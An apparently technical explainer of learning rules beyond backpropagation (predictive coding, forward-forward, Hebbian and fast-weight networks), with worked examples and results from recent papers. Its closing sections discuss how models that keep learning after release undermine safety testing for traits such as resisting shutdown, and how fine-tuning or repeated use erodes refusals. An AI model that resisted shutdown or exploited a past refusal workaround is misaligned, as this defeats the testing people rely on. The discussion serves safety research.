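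Width can have the same effect. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) proved that for suitably scaled linear networks, the relative difference between the predictive coding and backpropagation gradients shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width. As the network gets wider, the divisor, 5 in the example, approaches 1, so the energy approaches the ordinary loss. The paper also found that the two gradients agree closely in wide nonlinear networks, including transformers.

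Seely and Gould, at Sakana AI, changed the settling process. Their method, PC-ALM, gives each layer a running total of its past errors, which pushes the activations back towards their forward-pass values. In our example, h would return to 0.5 and the running total would reach a size of 2, which is the slope backpropagation computes for the hidden unit. They proved that in linear networks the method recovers backpropagation's exact gradients if the settling process is stable.

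Outside these conditions, predictive coding updates the weights using activations that the network has never produced in a forward pass. Some researchers think this is an advantage.

### Less interference

Song and colleagues (2024) use the term "prospective configuration" for learning in which the activations first move to a pattern that would predict the target better, and the weights then change to consolidate that pattern. They reported that predictive coding learned faster than backpropagation in several settings and did better when a network had to learn from one example at a time or from tasks in sequence.

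*Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz, 2026) explains part of this with a network that has one input, one hidden unit and two outputs. The input and all the weights are 1, so both outputs are 1. The targets are −1 and 1, so only the first output is wrong. A small backpropagation update moves the first output towards its target, but it also moves the second output half as far, away from its correct value, because both outputs depend on the same hidden unit.

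Under predictive coding, the hidden activation settles at 1/3. The second output's connection then gets a small correction that partly offsets the change in the hidden unit, so the second output moves only 0.4 times as far as the first. That is a modest improvement, but Oliviers and colleagues proved that the right learning rate for each layer removes the interference completely when a linear network learns from a single example. Here, making the output weights learn three times as fast is enough, while their equivalent adjustment for backpropagation changes nothing.

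Their theory predicts the largest advantage in deep, narrow and already trained networks. The theory fits the reports of less forgetting but doesn't fully explain them, because the basic measure concerns different outputs for the same input, whereas forgetting an earlier task usually means getting other inputs wrong. Oliviers and colleagues also note that most of the evidence for predictive coding's benefits comes from small models.

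The difference in interference between predictive coding and backpropagation is largest in deep, narrow networks, which are also where predictive coding has been hardest to scale. Widening these networks helps with scaling but brings the updates closer to backpropagation's, so some of predictive coding's benefit may disappear.

### Trust regions and saddle points

A trust-region method limits how far each step can go, because its approximation of the loss is reliable only nearby. Innocenti's thesis shows that settling does something similar to the activations. In the example, the energy is exactly

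0.5 − 2(h − 0.5) + 2.5(h − 0.5)².

The first two terms are a straight-line approximation of the loss around the forward pass, with the slope of −2 that backpropagation would use. The last term penalizes moving h away from its forward-pass value, and the penalty grows with the output's sensitivity to h. The total is smallest when h moves by 2/5 = 0.4, to 0.9. Settling therefore accounts for curvature, even though each unit only follows a slope. In larger nonlinear networks, this description is approximate.

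Predictive coding may therefore behave like gradient descent with a more elaborate optimizer. Pascanu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the difference in optimizer alone could affect how much the trained network forgets.

More specifically, the thesis predicts that predictive coding can escape saddle points faster than gradient descent on the loss. At a saddle point, the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Gradient descent slows down nearby because the slopes are tiny. The two-weight network has a saddle point at w1 = w2 = 0. The strongest downward curvature there is −2 for the loss and about −4.8 for the settled energy, so predictive coding escapes faster. With a third weight in the chain, the loss has no curvature at the origin, but the energy still has a curvature of −4 in the direction of the last weight. The thesis proves that, for linear networks of any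 depth, the energy curves downward in at least one direction at the origin.

Experiments supported this in nonlinear networks too. When both methods started very close to the origin and used SGD at the same learning rate, predictive coding escaped much sooner than backpropagation on image tasks. In another experiment, a network had to fit a rank-3 matrix, one built from three independent patterns. Gradient descent stalled at solutions of rank 0, 1 and 2 on the way. Predictive coding quickly left each of these solutions when started there.

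This could weaken one source of simplicity bias. If gradient descent adds patterns one at a time and stalls in between, a network whose training is stopped early will tend to have a simple solution. Predictive coding would spend less time at those simple solutions. But its training curves in the thesis also had a second plateau, so it probably still learns in stages, and escaping plateaus faster wouldn't necessarily change the final solution.

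The effect may also be small in modern networks. Standard starting weights are usually far from the origin, and Adam escapes saddles faster than SGD. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, move the saddle away from the origin.

The thesis also proves that the energy has flatter minima than the loss in the two-weight network, and argues that this makes training more robust to changes in the weights. In the example, however, dividing the loss by 1 + w2² flattens it without making the network's output less sensitive to its weights.

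### Why deep networks failed

*μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) identified two reasons why predictive coding had failed in very deep networks. The first is that the activations settle slowly. With a single hidden unit, the energy is a bowl with its lowest point at 0.9. With many layers, it becomes more like a long, narrow valley. The steep sides force the activations to take small steps, so they move slowly along the nearly flat floor. This problem gets worse with width, training and especially depth. The second reason is that activations can shrink towards zero or grow out of control as they pass through the layers, so settling starts from a poor point.

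μPC fixes only the second problem. It uses residual connections and multiplies the contribution of each layer by a constant that depends on the network's width and depth. Networks with up to 128 layers then trained reliably. They reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, after five passes through the data, and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, in fewer than fifteen. Learning rates that worked for an 8-layer network also worked at 128 layers.

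Innocenti and colleagues describe the accuracy as competitive, but these tasks don't need such deep networks. Seely and Gould later tested predictive coding with similar scaling and found that it still performed worse than backpropagation in deep, narrow networks. PC-ALM closed that gap on both datasets in networks of up to 128 layers, using about twice as many settling steps as layers. On ResNet-18, a standard image network, it did better than predictive coding but worse than backpropagation.

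The deepest μPC networks were only about four times as wide as they were deep. In untrained linear networks, the energy came close to the ordinary loss at a much higher width-to-depth ratio, about 32. So μPC probably didn't succeed just by reproducing backpropagation.

According to Innocenti's October 2025 thesis, nobody had shown that predictive coding could handle ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and it was unknown whether the method could train a standard transformer. The computation needed for settling also grows at least in proportion to depth, so networks with over 100 layers need roughly a hundred times as much for settling as for backpropagation's single forward pass. The thesis concludes that predictive coding offers no practical advantage on GPUs.

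### Equilibrium propagation and ImageNet

Equilibrium propagation, which Scellier and Bengio introduced in 2017, is closely related to predictive coding and suits physical devices, because some of them, such as networks of electrical resistors, settle into a low-energy state by themselves. The method lets the system settle with only the input fixed, then nudges the output towards the target and lets the system settle again. The difference between the two states, divided by the strength of the nudge, gives an estimate of the gradient for each connection. The estimate approaches the exact gradient as the nudge gets weaker. Researchers have trained small physical networks this way.

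In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) applied this method to predictive coding, where the first settled state is the forward pass. Their best version compares a nudge towards the target with an equal nudge away from it. They trained a ten-layer convolutional network on full-size ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from the network's top five guesses for 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.20% under backpropagation. Its top guess was wrong for 33.81% of images, compared with 32.35% under backpropagation.

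This answers the question about ImageNet raised in the thesis, at least for a fairly shallow network. In tests on a smaller version of ImageNet, nudging did much better than the more usual method, which sets the output to a value between the prediction and the target. Much of that advantage seems to come from nudging's compatibility with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, since nudging with squared error did significantly worse.

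The result is less informative about prospective configuration, because a weak nudge barely moves the activations and the updates stay close to backpropagation's. In Kerjan and colleagues' smaller experiments, the training curves changed with the batch size but hardly at all between the two methods. Networks trained with a weak nudge should share most of gradient descent's implicit bias, but those trained with the target fully fixed might not.

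Even with the ImageNet network, it is unclear whether predictive coding can train a competitive language model. Its gradients closely match backpropagation's in wide transformers, which is encouraging, but that is also the regime where it offers the least beyond what backpropagation already does.

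## Forward-forward learning: giving every layer its own objective

Forward-forward learning trains each layer to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. No error passes between layers, and the method never measures how wrong the network's output is. Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s, proposed the method in December 2022.

### Two forward passes

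The network runs forward once on real ("positive") data and once on false ("negative") data, with no backward pass. *Mono-Forward* (Gong, Li and Abdulla, 2025) describes how to make both from labelled images. The first few pixels of each image encode a label, one pixel per category. The label is correct in positive examples and wrong in negative ones.

Each layer then computes its goodness, the sum of its squared activations:

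G = Σ h²

Each layer converts its goodness, G, into a probability that the example is real, p = 1/(1 + e^(θ − G)), where θ is a threshold. The layer's loss is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. The layer updates its own weights by gradient descent on this loss, without using any other layer's loss.

In the two-weight network, the hidden activation is 0.5, so its goodness is 0.25. With a threshold of 1, the probability of "real" is 1/(1 + e^0.75), or about 0.32. If the example is real, the slope of the loss with respect to the goodness is −(1 − 0.32) = −0.68. The slope of the goodness with respect to w1 is 2 · 0.5 · 1 = 1, so the upward push on w1 is 0.68. With a learning rate of 0.1, w1 goes from 0.5 to about 0.57. If the example were false, the push would be 0.32 downward.

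This calculation doesn't use the overall loss, w2 or the target of 2, so the push would be the same if the target were −2. The right answer can affect the hidden layers only if it is part of the input.

Before passing its activations on, a layer divides them by their overall length. Without this step, the next layer could get a good score by copying its input, since the length already shows whether the example is real. After it, only the pattern of activity remains. (In the two-weight network, the second unit would always receive 0.5/0.5 = 1 and learn nothing about the input, so forward-forward learning needs wider layers.)

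To classify a new image, the network runs once with each possible label, adds up the goodness of its layers each time and picks the label with the highest total, so ten categories take ten forward passes. A faster option is to train a linear classifier on the hidden activations while keeping the network's weights fixed.

Giannitrapani and Frezza (2026), in *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective*, showed that the sum of squares is the best possible goodness score if a layer's weighted sums follow the same bell curve in every direction and are simply larger for real examples. In their networks, however, the typical size of these sums for real images was only 1.0 to 1.2 times that for distorted ones. They also found that versions that reward only the difference in goodness between a real and a distorted example can improve their loss just by enlarging the weights. If the scores are 3 and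 2, doubling the weights makes them 12 and 8, which improves the loss although the layer tells the examples apart no better. A goodness score that ignores the scale of the weights closed 16% to 61% of the gap to backpropagation.

### Goodness or locality?

Forward-forward learning could fall short because goodness is a poor objective or because each layer learns alone. Gong and colleagues tested this with a network of two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. They kept the goodness objective but let its gradient flow through the whole network:

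| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Forward-forward | 48.6% |
| Goodness with a full gradient | 50.1% |
| Goodness with a full gradient, comparing against all wrong labels | 53.3% |
| Backpropagation | 58.4% |

Removing locality closed only 1.5 points of the almost 10-point gap. Ordinary forward-forward learning compares the right label with only one wrong label at a time, which explains part of the remaining gap.

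Mono-Forward keeps forward-forward's local learning but drops its goodness objective. Each layer gets a small linear classifier that predicts the category from that layer's activations, and the two are trained together with cross-entropy loss. Activations pass to the next layer, but no gradient comes back. Training needs one forward pass and no false data. On slightly larger fully connected networks, Mono-Forward reached 58.3% on CIFAR-10, against 58.9% for backpropagation. In a four-layer convolutional network, it trailed backpropagation by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 points on CIFAR-100.

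Local classification losses are older than forward-forward learning, and many versions use a larger auxiliary network instead of a linear classifier. *Scaling Supervised Local Learning with Augmented Auxiliary Networks* (2024) describes one such method, AugLocal. The auxiliary network makes the layer's objective less short-sighted, but training uses backpropagation within that network, so the learning is less local.

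### The cost of locality in deeper networks

Two hidden layers are too few to show how much locality reduces accuracy in a deep network. In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) trained ResNets with 18 to 108 layers on CIFAR-10, using backpropagation, plain forward-forward learning, four variants of it that also use goodness, and three local rules that train each block of the network directly on the labels. They measured accuracy by applying a linear classifier to each network's features. Accuracy was 95% to 96% with backpropagation, 87% to 90% with the label-based rules, and 29% to 42% with the goodness rules.

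Wu and colleagues argue that the gap grows with depth, but their evidence is mixed. When they deepened a small convolutional network from three layers to nine, backpropagation improved from 79.3% to 86.1%, while one form of local cross-entropy stayed between 82% and 83%. AugLocal kept up with backpropagation, reaching 86.7% at nine layers. Plain forward-forward learning stayed 31 to 33 points behind at every depth. In the ResNets, the gap between backpropagation and the best local rule narrowed from 6.1 points at 18 layers to 5.4 at 108. On CIFAR-100, it narrowed from 13.1 points to 11.1.

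Task difficulty mattered more consistently. At 108 layers, the best local rule matched backpropagation on MNIST but trailed it by 8 to 11 points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Each of these ResNet results comes from a single run.

The most informative experiment used a 12-layer convolutional network and the goodness objective throughout. Wu and colleagues divided the network into blocks and let gradients flow within each block but not between blocks:

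| Blocks | Layers per block | Accuracy | Effective rank of the error signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 53.0% | 2.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 58.1% | 5.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 67.6% | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 72.2% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 76.2% | 7.6 |
| 1 | 12 | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| Backpropagation | 12 | 85.7% | 31.7 |

Letting the gradient through the whole network closed about 26 points of the 33-point gap. The other 7 reflect the goodness objective and other differences from the backpropagation run. Locality was the larger problem here, whereas goodness was the larger problem in the two-layer network that Gong and colleagues tested. Larger blocks also meant fewer separate optimizers and goodness scores, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the gradient.

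The last column concerns the error signal, which is the list of desired changes to a layer's activations for each image during training. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions these signals cover. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the average squared strengths of the signals along perpendicular directions, the effective rank is (Σλ)²/Σλ². It is 10 for ten equal strengths and about 1 when one strength dominates.

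Goodness produces a low rank because the slope of h² is 2h, so the error signal always points along the layer's own activations. If two images produce similar activations, their error signals point along nearly the same line, and the layer has trouble learning to separate them. Backpropagation can send different errors to the same two images when they need different outputs.

Wu and colleagues prove that representations collapse in this way as depth increases, but the proof assumes that each layer's weights are independent random draws, which isn't true after training. Effective rank doesn't fully explain accuracy either, since it was 5.1 with both two and four layers per block, yet accuracy differed by 14 points. In a three-layer network, evening out each update across directions, much as Muon does, raised forward-forward learning's accuracy from 47.4% to 57.7%, still 21 points below backpropagation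 with the same treatment.

Implementation also matters a lot. In another of the group's tests, plain forward-forward learning reached 73.7% on a three-layer convolutional network, compared with 48.0% in the main benchmark.

### Synthetic tasks and real photographs

In *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, Chen (2026) used a stronger variant, DTG-FF, whose image version gives each layer a classification loss based on its squared activations. The synthetic task was to predict labels that a small random network had assigned to made-up inputs. With 5 categories, DTG-FF was 0.2 points behind a matched network trained by backpropagation, and with 50 it was 2.0 points ahead.

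The trend reversed on photographs. DTG-FF scored 91.3% on CIFAR-10 and 67.3% on CIFAR-100, while backpropagation scored 93.7% and 73.2%. The gap therefore grew from 2.4 to 5.9 points as the number of categories rose from 10 to 100. Chen suggests that extra categories in the synthetic task mainly add outputs, whereas extra categories of photographs also require finer distinctions. CIFAR-100 allows a partial test of this explanation because its images also have 20 broad labels. In that test, the gap was 8.0 points with the broad labels and 11.4 with the fine ones, but both methods were still improving when training stopped.

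DTG-FF reached 49.4% on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 categories. Chen compares this with 75.6% for a different network that learned its features by backpropagation without labels. Chen also lists a forward-forward variant from the same period that reached 73.0% with another architecture, so 49.4% is not a limit on forward-forward learning.

The memory savings were also disappointing. On an 8 GB graphics card, DTG-FF used 7.90 GB and processed 138 images per second. Backpropagation used 4.18 GB and processed 157 images per second when it split each batch in two and added up the gradients.

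### Language models

The gap was largest when Wu and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next token. Here, forward-forward learning compared the true next token with a few random wrong ones at each layer. Local cross-entropy gave each layer its own classifier over the whole vocabulary. The table shows perplexity, where lower is better:

| Model size | Backpropagation | Local cross-entropy | Forward-forward |
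|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 16 million | 68 | 84 | 313 |
| 30 million | 48 | 64 | 275 |
| 51 million | 39 | 54 | 256 |
| 124 million | 28 | 42 | 258 |

As models grew, forward-forward learning stopped improving at about 51 million weights. Local cross-entropy kept improving but fell further behind backpropagation, from 1.2 times its perplexity to 1.5 times. The largest models trained on the same 50 million tokens about 50 times, so repeated data might explain some of the trend. The comparison also favored local cross-entropy in one respect, because its extra classifiers brought the largest model to 587 million weights during training.

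Local training can come closer to matching backpropagation when each objective covers a larger block of layers. Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, divided models with about 125 million and 400 million weights into two or four blocks. When each block had a simple auxiliary network, perplexity with two blocks was 4% to 5% higher than with backpropagation. With four blocks, it was 14% higher for the smaller model and 12% higher for the larger one. The larger model had twice as many layers per block, which might explain why its perplexity rose less.

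*SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by using 24 layers at every size. With four blocks, the perplexity gap shrank from 11.2% at 340 million weights to 6.1% at 2 billion. Every block makes predictions through a copy of the final block's output weights from the previous training step, so some information travels down from the top of the network, although no gradient does. Because no block waits for an error from above, the method also ran up to 1.44 times as fast as the best backpropagation setup measured on eight GPUs.

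So language models that learn one layer at a time don't close the gap with backpropagation as they scale. Models with a few large blocks can come fairly close, but they still use backpropagation for most of their credit assignment.

### What a greedy layer throws away

A local objective rewards a layer for features that are useful immediately. Suppose the right answer is the exclusive-or of two bits, a third bit agrees with the answer 90% of the time, and the first layer can pass on only two of the three. A linear classifier using the first two bits can reach at most 75% accuracy, so a layer with a local classification loss should keep the third. The next layer can then reach at most 90% accuracy. The overall loss would favour passing on the first two bits, because the next layer could combine them and always be right.

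In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 in separate modules. As they increased the number of modules from 1 to 16, the error rate rose from 7.4% to 24.6%. The first modules produced features that were much easier for a linear classifier to use than backpropagation's early features, but later modules hardly improved on them. The researchers also trained a new network to recover the image's category from each layer's features, and found that the early modules had lost information about it. Under backpropagation, that information stayed roughly constant through the network while other details of the image faded.

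*Go beyond End-to-End Training* (2023) argues that information about the answer can only shrink from one isolated module to the next, which is equally true of layers trained by backpropagation. But backpropagation penalizes an early layer for losing something a later layer needs. It can also repair slightly wrong features, which *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) identifies as central to how deep networks learn. If a first layer trains alone and then stays fixed, the second layer receives only the flawed features and may be unable to undo the error, as *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019) points out.

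Language models show a similar pattern. In the four-block models that Moon and colleagues trained, the first block predicted the next token almost as well as the whole network did. Training the first block to also predict the token after next reduced the larger model's perplexity gap from 7.8% to 6.4%. Training every block except the last this way increased the gap to 9.0%. A plausible reason is that many later layers can still use the first block's features, while the later blocks' features are needed mainly for predicting the next token.

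Greedy training should therefore be implicitly biased towards features that predict the answer by themselves over features that are useful only in combination. Moon and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Laskin and colleagues that fits this, in which locally trained networks were worse at memorizing random labels than networks trained with backpropagation. The bias should be weaker with large blocks. In a 40-million-weight language model, Yin and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.70 between their method's local gradients and backpropagation's, compared with 0.52 when each block had its own output weights. So the blocks' updates point roughly the same way as backpropagation's, even though each block has a separate objective.

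## Hebbian learning, and networks whose weights keep changing in use

Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed the idea in 1949 to explain how brains learn. The basic Hebbian rule has no score to improve, unlike forward-forward learning, which gives each layer one. Updating a connection requires only the activity at its two ends, so a network could keep learning after training, while people are using it.

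### Hebb's rule and Oja's correction

For a connection with weight w, input x and output y, Hebb's rule is

Δw = η·y·x

where η is the learning rate. In the two-weight network, the input is 1 and the hidden activation equals w1, so each update adds η·w1 to w1. With η = 0.1, the weight grows by 10% every time. It starts at 0.5 and reaches about 6,890 after 100 updates. A larger weight produces a larger output, which produces a larger update, so the growth never stops.

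In 1982 the computer scientist Erkki Oja added a term that shrinks the weight when the output is large:

Δw = η·y·(x − y·w)

Now w1 settles at 1, where the two terms cancel, and so does w2 if it follows the same rule. The network's output is then 1, as it was at the start, and the loss is still 0.5, because neither rule uses the target.

For a neuron with many inputs, Oja's rule finds the main direction of variation in the data. Suppose the neuron is linear and its inputs average zero. Let C be the matrix of average products of pairs of inputs, and let s = wᵀCw, which is the average of y². Averaged over the data, the update is

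Δw = η·(Cw − s·w).

The vector w has a component along each eigenvector of C. These eigenvectors are the perpendicular directions in which the inputs vary without correlation. If the variances along them are λ₁ > λ₂ > …, component i grows at the rate λᵢ − s. Since s is the same for every component, the first one outgrows component i by a factor of e^((λ₁ − λᵢ)t) over training time t, and w turns towards the direction of largest variance. The squared length of w changes at the rate 2s(1 − |w|²), so the length increases when it is below 1, decreases when it is above 1, and settles at 1.

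With two inputs of variance 1 and correlation 0.8, for example, the variance is 1.8 along (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1). Both weights end at about 0.71, or both at −0.71. Hebb's original rule turns w towards the same direction just as fast, but the length of w grows without limit.

The main direction isn't necessarily useful. In small patches of a photograph, it is usually overall brightness, which helps little in recognizing what the photograph shows.

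### SoftHebb

If every neuron in a layer followed Oja's rule separately, they would all find the same direction, so Hebbian networks usually make neurons compete. Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, trained networks of several layers with a competitive rule called SoftHebb. If neuron k has weighted sum uₖ, its share of the update is

yₖ = e^(uₖ/τ) / Σ e^(uₗ/τ)

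and its weights change by

Δwᵢₖ = η·yₖ·(xᵢ − uₖ·wᵢₖ).

The temperature τ controls how sharp the competition is. At a temperature of 1, sums of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The most active neuron applies this update, and the others apply it with the sign reversed, which pushes them towards different patterns.

Each layer sees the training images once, without labels, and then stays fixed while the next layer learns. Only a linear classifier on top uses the labels. Journé and colleagues compared this with backpropagation through the same convolutional networks:

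| Dataset | SoftHebb | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.35% | 99.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 84.0% |
| STL-10 | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet | 81.0% | 85.3% |

STL-10 has few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, so a method that learns without labels has an advantage there.

The results are much worse on harder data. SoftHebb reached 27.3% accuracy on the full ImageNet, compared with 14.0% for the same network with random hidden weights. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (Hua, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared SoftHebb with backpropagation on ImageNet using the same architecture, and reported 26.1% for SoftHebb and 58.8% for backpropagation.

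Depth is the other limit. The deepest SoftHebb network had six layers, and adding layers helped only when each was much wider than the last (four times as wide in the main experiments). In fully connected networks, adding a second hidden layer lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.9% to 32.9%. Journé and colleagues tested the method only on images and say it is unclear how to apply it to ordinary deep architectures.

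Accuracy on CIFAR-10 has barely changed since. *Rethinking Hebbian Principle* (2025) reports 81.1% without labels, and *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) reports 80.7% with a rule in which the labels determine whether a neuron's update is positive or negative. The networks differ, so these results don't prove that accuracy has reached a limit. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) measured how much accuracy one such network loses by learning locally. Letting gradients cross between its parts added 3.3 points on CIFAR-10.

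### Rules with a third factor

In a three-factor rule, a connection changes only when a further signal arrives, such as a reward. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (2018), a review of the evidence from neuroscience, describes how this could work when the reward comes late. Joint activity leaves a temporary mark on the connection, called an eligibility trace. The weight changes by the trace e times the third factor M:

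Δw = η·M·e

If M is zero, nothing changes. In the brain, M could be a chemical such as dopamine that reaches many connections at once.

A third factor can signal whether a network did well, but this isn't enough for credit assignment. Suppose both connections in the two-weight network use the Hebbian product as their trace, and M is the target minus the output. With a target of 2, both weights grow until the output is right, ending at about 0.81 and 2.46. With a target of −2, M is negative and both weights shrink. But as w1 approaches zero, so do the Hebbian products, and learning stalls with an output near 0. Gradient descent would take w1 through zero to −0.93 and reach the target, because its update for w1 depends on the error times w2 rather than the error times w1.

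Whether a three-factor rule estimates the gradient depends on what the factors are. Node perturbation multiplies a connection's input, the noise added to the unit that receives it, and the change in loss. This three-factor rule does estimate the gradient, because its second factor is noise rather than the unit's ordinary activity.

Hua and colleagues combined a SoftHebb-like rule with a much more informative third factor. The local rule sets the size of each weight's change, and the sign of that weight's gradient sets the direction. On ImageNet, a 50-layer ResNet trained with this method reached 73.1%, against 76.0% with backpropagation. But an ordinary backward pass supplies those signs, one for each of the network's more than 20 million weights, so the method is closer to an unusual optimizer than to an alternative to backpropagation. The Hebbian part did matter. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer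 ResNet scored 86.7% with it and 63.2% when every weight changed by the same amount, although that baseline lacked momentum and other common aids.

### Fast weights

Hebbian rules have been more successful as a form of short-term memory. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025), a primer, describes networks with two sets of weights. Ordinary training sets the slow weights, which then stay fixed. The slow weights determine how the fast weights change with every new piece of input.

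For each token, the slow weights produce a key k, which acts as a label, and a value v, which is the content to remember. The simplest version adds their product to a matrix of fast weights:

W ← W + v·kᵀ

This is Hebb's rule, where the key is the activity at the input end of each connection and the value is the activity at the output end. To recall something, the network multiplies W by a query.

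Suppose the network stores the value 3 under the key (1, 0) and the value 5 under the key (0, 1). The fast weights are then (3, 5), and the query (1, 0) returns 3. If the second key had been (0.6, 0.8), the same query would have returned 3 + 0.6 · 5 = 6, because the two keys overlap. Training the slow weights by backpropagation teaches the network to produce keys that keep this interference low.

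Linear attention, a simplified form of attention, does exactly this calculation. An ordinary transformer instead stores each key and value separately, so its memory grows with the length of the text while its weights stay the same.

### Two recent examples

Chaudhary (2025), in *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers*, added fast weights to small transformers of the kind used for language. The tasks were artificial ones, not language. The fast weights start at zero for each sequence and change at every step by

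w ← (1 − η)·w + η·α·(p·q)

where p and q are the activities at the two ends and α is a learned rate for that connection. The network sets η itself at each step, so η works as a third factor. A second version replaces p·q with the gradient of a loss that the network constructs from its own outputs. Backpropagation trains the slow weights and the learned rates in both versions. In use, the Hebbian version needs no gradients, but the second version still does.

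| Task | Hebbian | Gradient-based | No fast weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence after a delay, recall | 72.7% | 74.5% | 72.1% |
| Remembering cues and rewards, loss | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| Classifying small photographs from one example each | 31.9% | 27.4% | 28.9% |
| Classifying handwritten characters from one example each | 23.7% | 20.1% | 19.2% |

The Hebbian rule did best on both classification tasks, but no version scored much above the 20% expected from guessing among the five categories. On the copying task, its advantage was smaller than the variation between runs, and each run trained on only 100 sequences. Fast weights didn't help on the task of linking cues to rewards, and Chaudhary suggests that these associations were simple enough for fixed weights.

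*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a full language model built on the same division. It is a network of neurons with one set of fixed connections and one that changes as the model reads. When activity in neuron i comes just before activity in neuron j, the changing connection from i to j grows by the product of the two activities. The changing connections are the model's working memory, and some of them respond to single concepts.

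The group used ordinary backpropagation to train a version that runs efficiently on GPUs. With the same training data, it roughly matched transformers of the GPT-2 design on language and translation at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion weights. So Hebbian updates can provide the working memory of a competent language model, though the comparison was with a design from 2019. The model's general knowledge of language is in its fixed connections, which were still learned by backpropagation.

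Kosowski and colleagues leave open how working memory might pass into long-term memory, though they expect the transfer would begin after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. The Dragon Hatchling therefore currently does not learn permanently from use.

### Three kinds of drift

Developers test a model before release for traits such as willingness to help with crimes or to resist shutdown. If the model keeps learning after release, the results apply to an earlier version of it. How serious this is depends on which weights change and how long the changes last.

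Fine-tuning changes the slow weights permanently, but in separate steps, so developers can test each new version before releasing it.

Fast weights that reset after each conversation are safer in one respect, because a bad change doesn't carry over to the next conversation. Every conversation starts from the same state, so testers can examine that state and run many conversations from it, although a very long conversation could still reach a state they never tested. Ordinary transformers have much the same problem, since earlier text can change how they behave without changing any weights.

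The hardest case is a model whose changes accumulate, either because its fast weights never reset or because their changes gradually pass into the slow weights. Each copy then has its own history, and nobody may ever decide to release a new version. Decay helps a little. Under Chaudhary's rule with η fixed at 0.08, an update loses over 90% of its strength within 30 steps. But if the inputs keep pushing the weights in the same direction, the weights will still move that way.

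Hebbian learning might also cause a different kind of drift than fine-tuning does. The basic rule strengthens whatever connections were just active, so a network tends to repeat what it has done. Kosowski and colleagues point out that a system like theirs would reach similar conclusions faster if it ran again with its updated connections. If such changes persisted, a habit of refusing harmful requests might become stronger with use, but a trick that got past the refusal once might also work more easily the next time.

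### Keeping earlier behaviour without an overall loss

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes the aim as minimizing a single loss summed over old and new tasks. Developers can approximate that sum by mixing old examples into the new training data, or by adding a penalty for changing weights that mattered for the old tasks. They can also put new knowledge in separate modules and freeze the rest.

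A purely local rule has no overall loss to which designers could add a term for keeping earlier behaviour. If the correlation between the neuron's two inputs changes from 0.8 to −0.8 after deployment, Oja's rule will turn the weights from (0.71, 0.71) towards (0.71, −0.71). The rule applies the same update to new data as to old, whether or not anyone wanted the neuron to change.

There are still ways to limit the change. A third factor can stop learning in situations where it seems risky, and if that factor is a reward, the reward can include a penalty for bad behaviour. A network can also reset its weights, or pull each one back towards its tested value w₀:

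Δw = η·y·(x − y·w) − κ·(w − w₀)

This anchoring is local because each connection only has to store one extra number, and κ sets how strong the pull is. But the anchor resists changes to the weights whether or not they affect the network's behaviour. In the two-weight network, weights of 1 and 2 give an output of 2. Moving to 2 and 1 leaves the output unchanged, while moving to 2 and 3 raises it to 6. The anchor resists both moves equally because they are the same distance from the original weights. A rule that treated them differently would need information about how each weight affects the output, which backpropagation calculates.

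### Evidence from gradient fine-tuning

The best evidence on drifting values comes from language models fine-tuned with gradients. An overall loss with no term for a behaviour doesn't prevent that behaviour from drifting. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

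Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models on four harmless datasets in turn, covering general instructions, math, medicine and reading comprehension. They averaged the success rate of harmful requests over the four stages. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 2.1% for Qwen2.5 and 3.2% for Llama.

| Method | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
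| Penalty for changing the model's outputs | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Random fifth of the examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Fifth of the examples with middling gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

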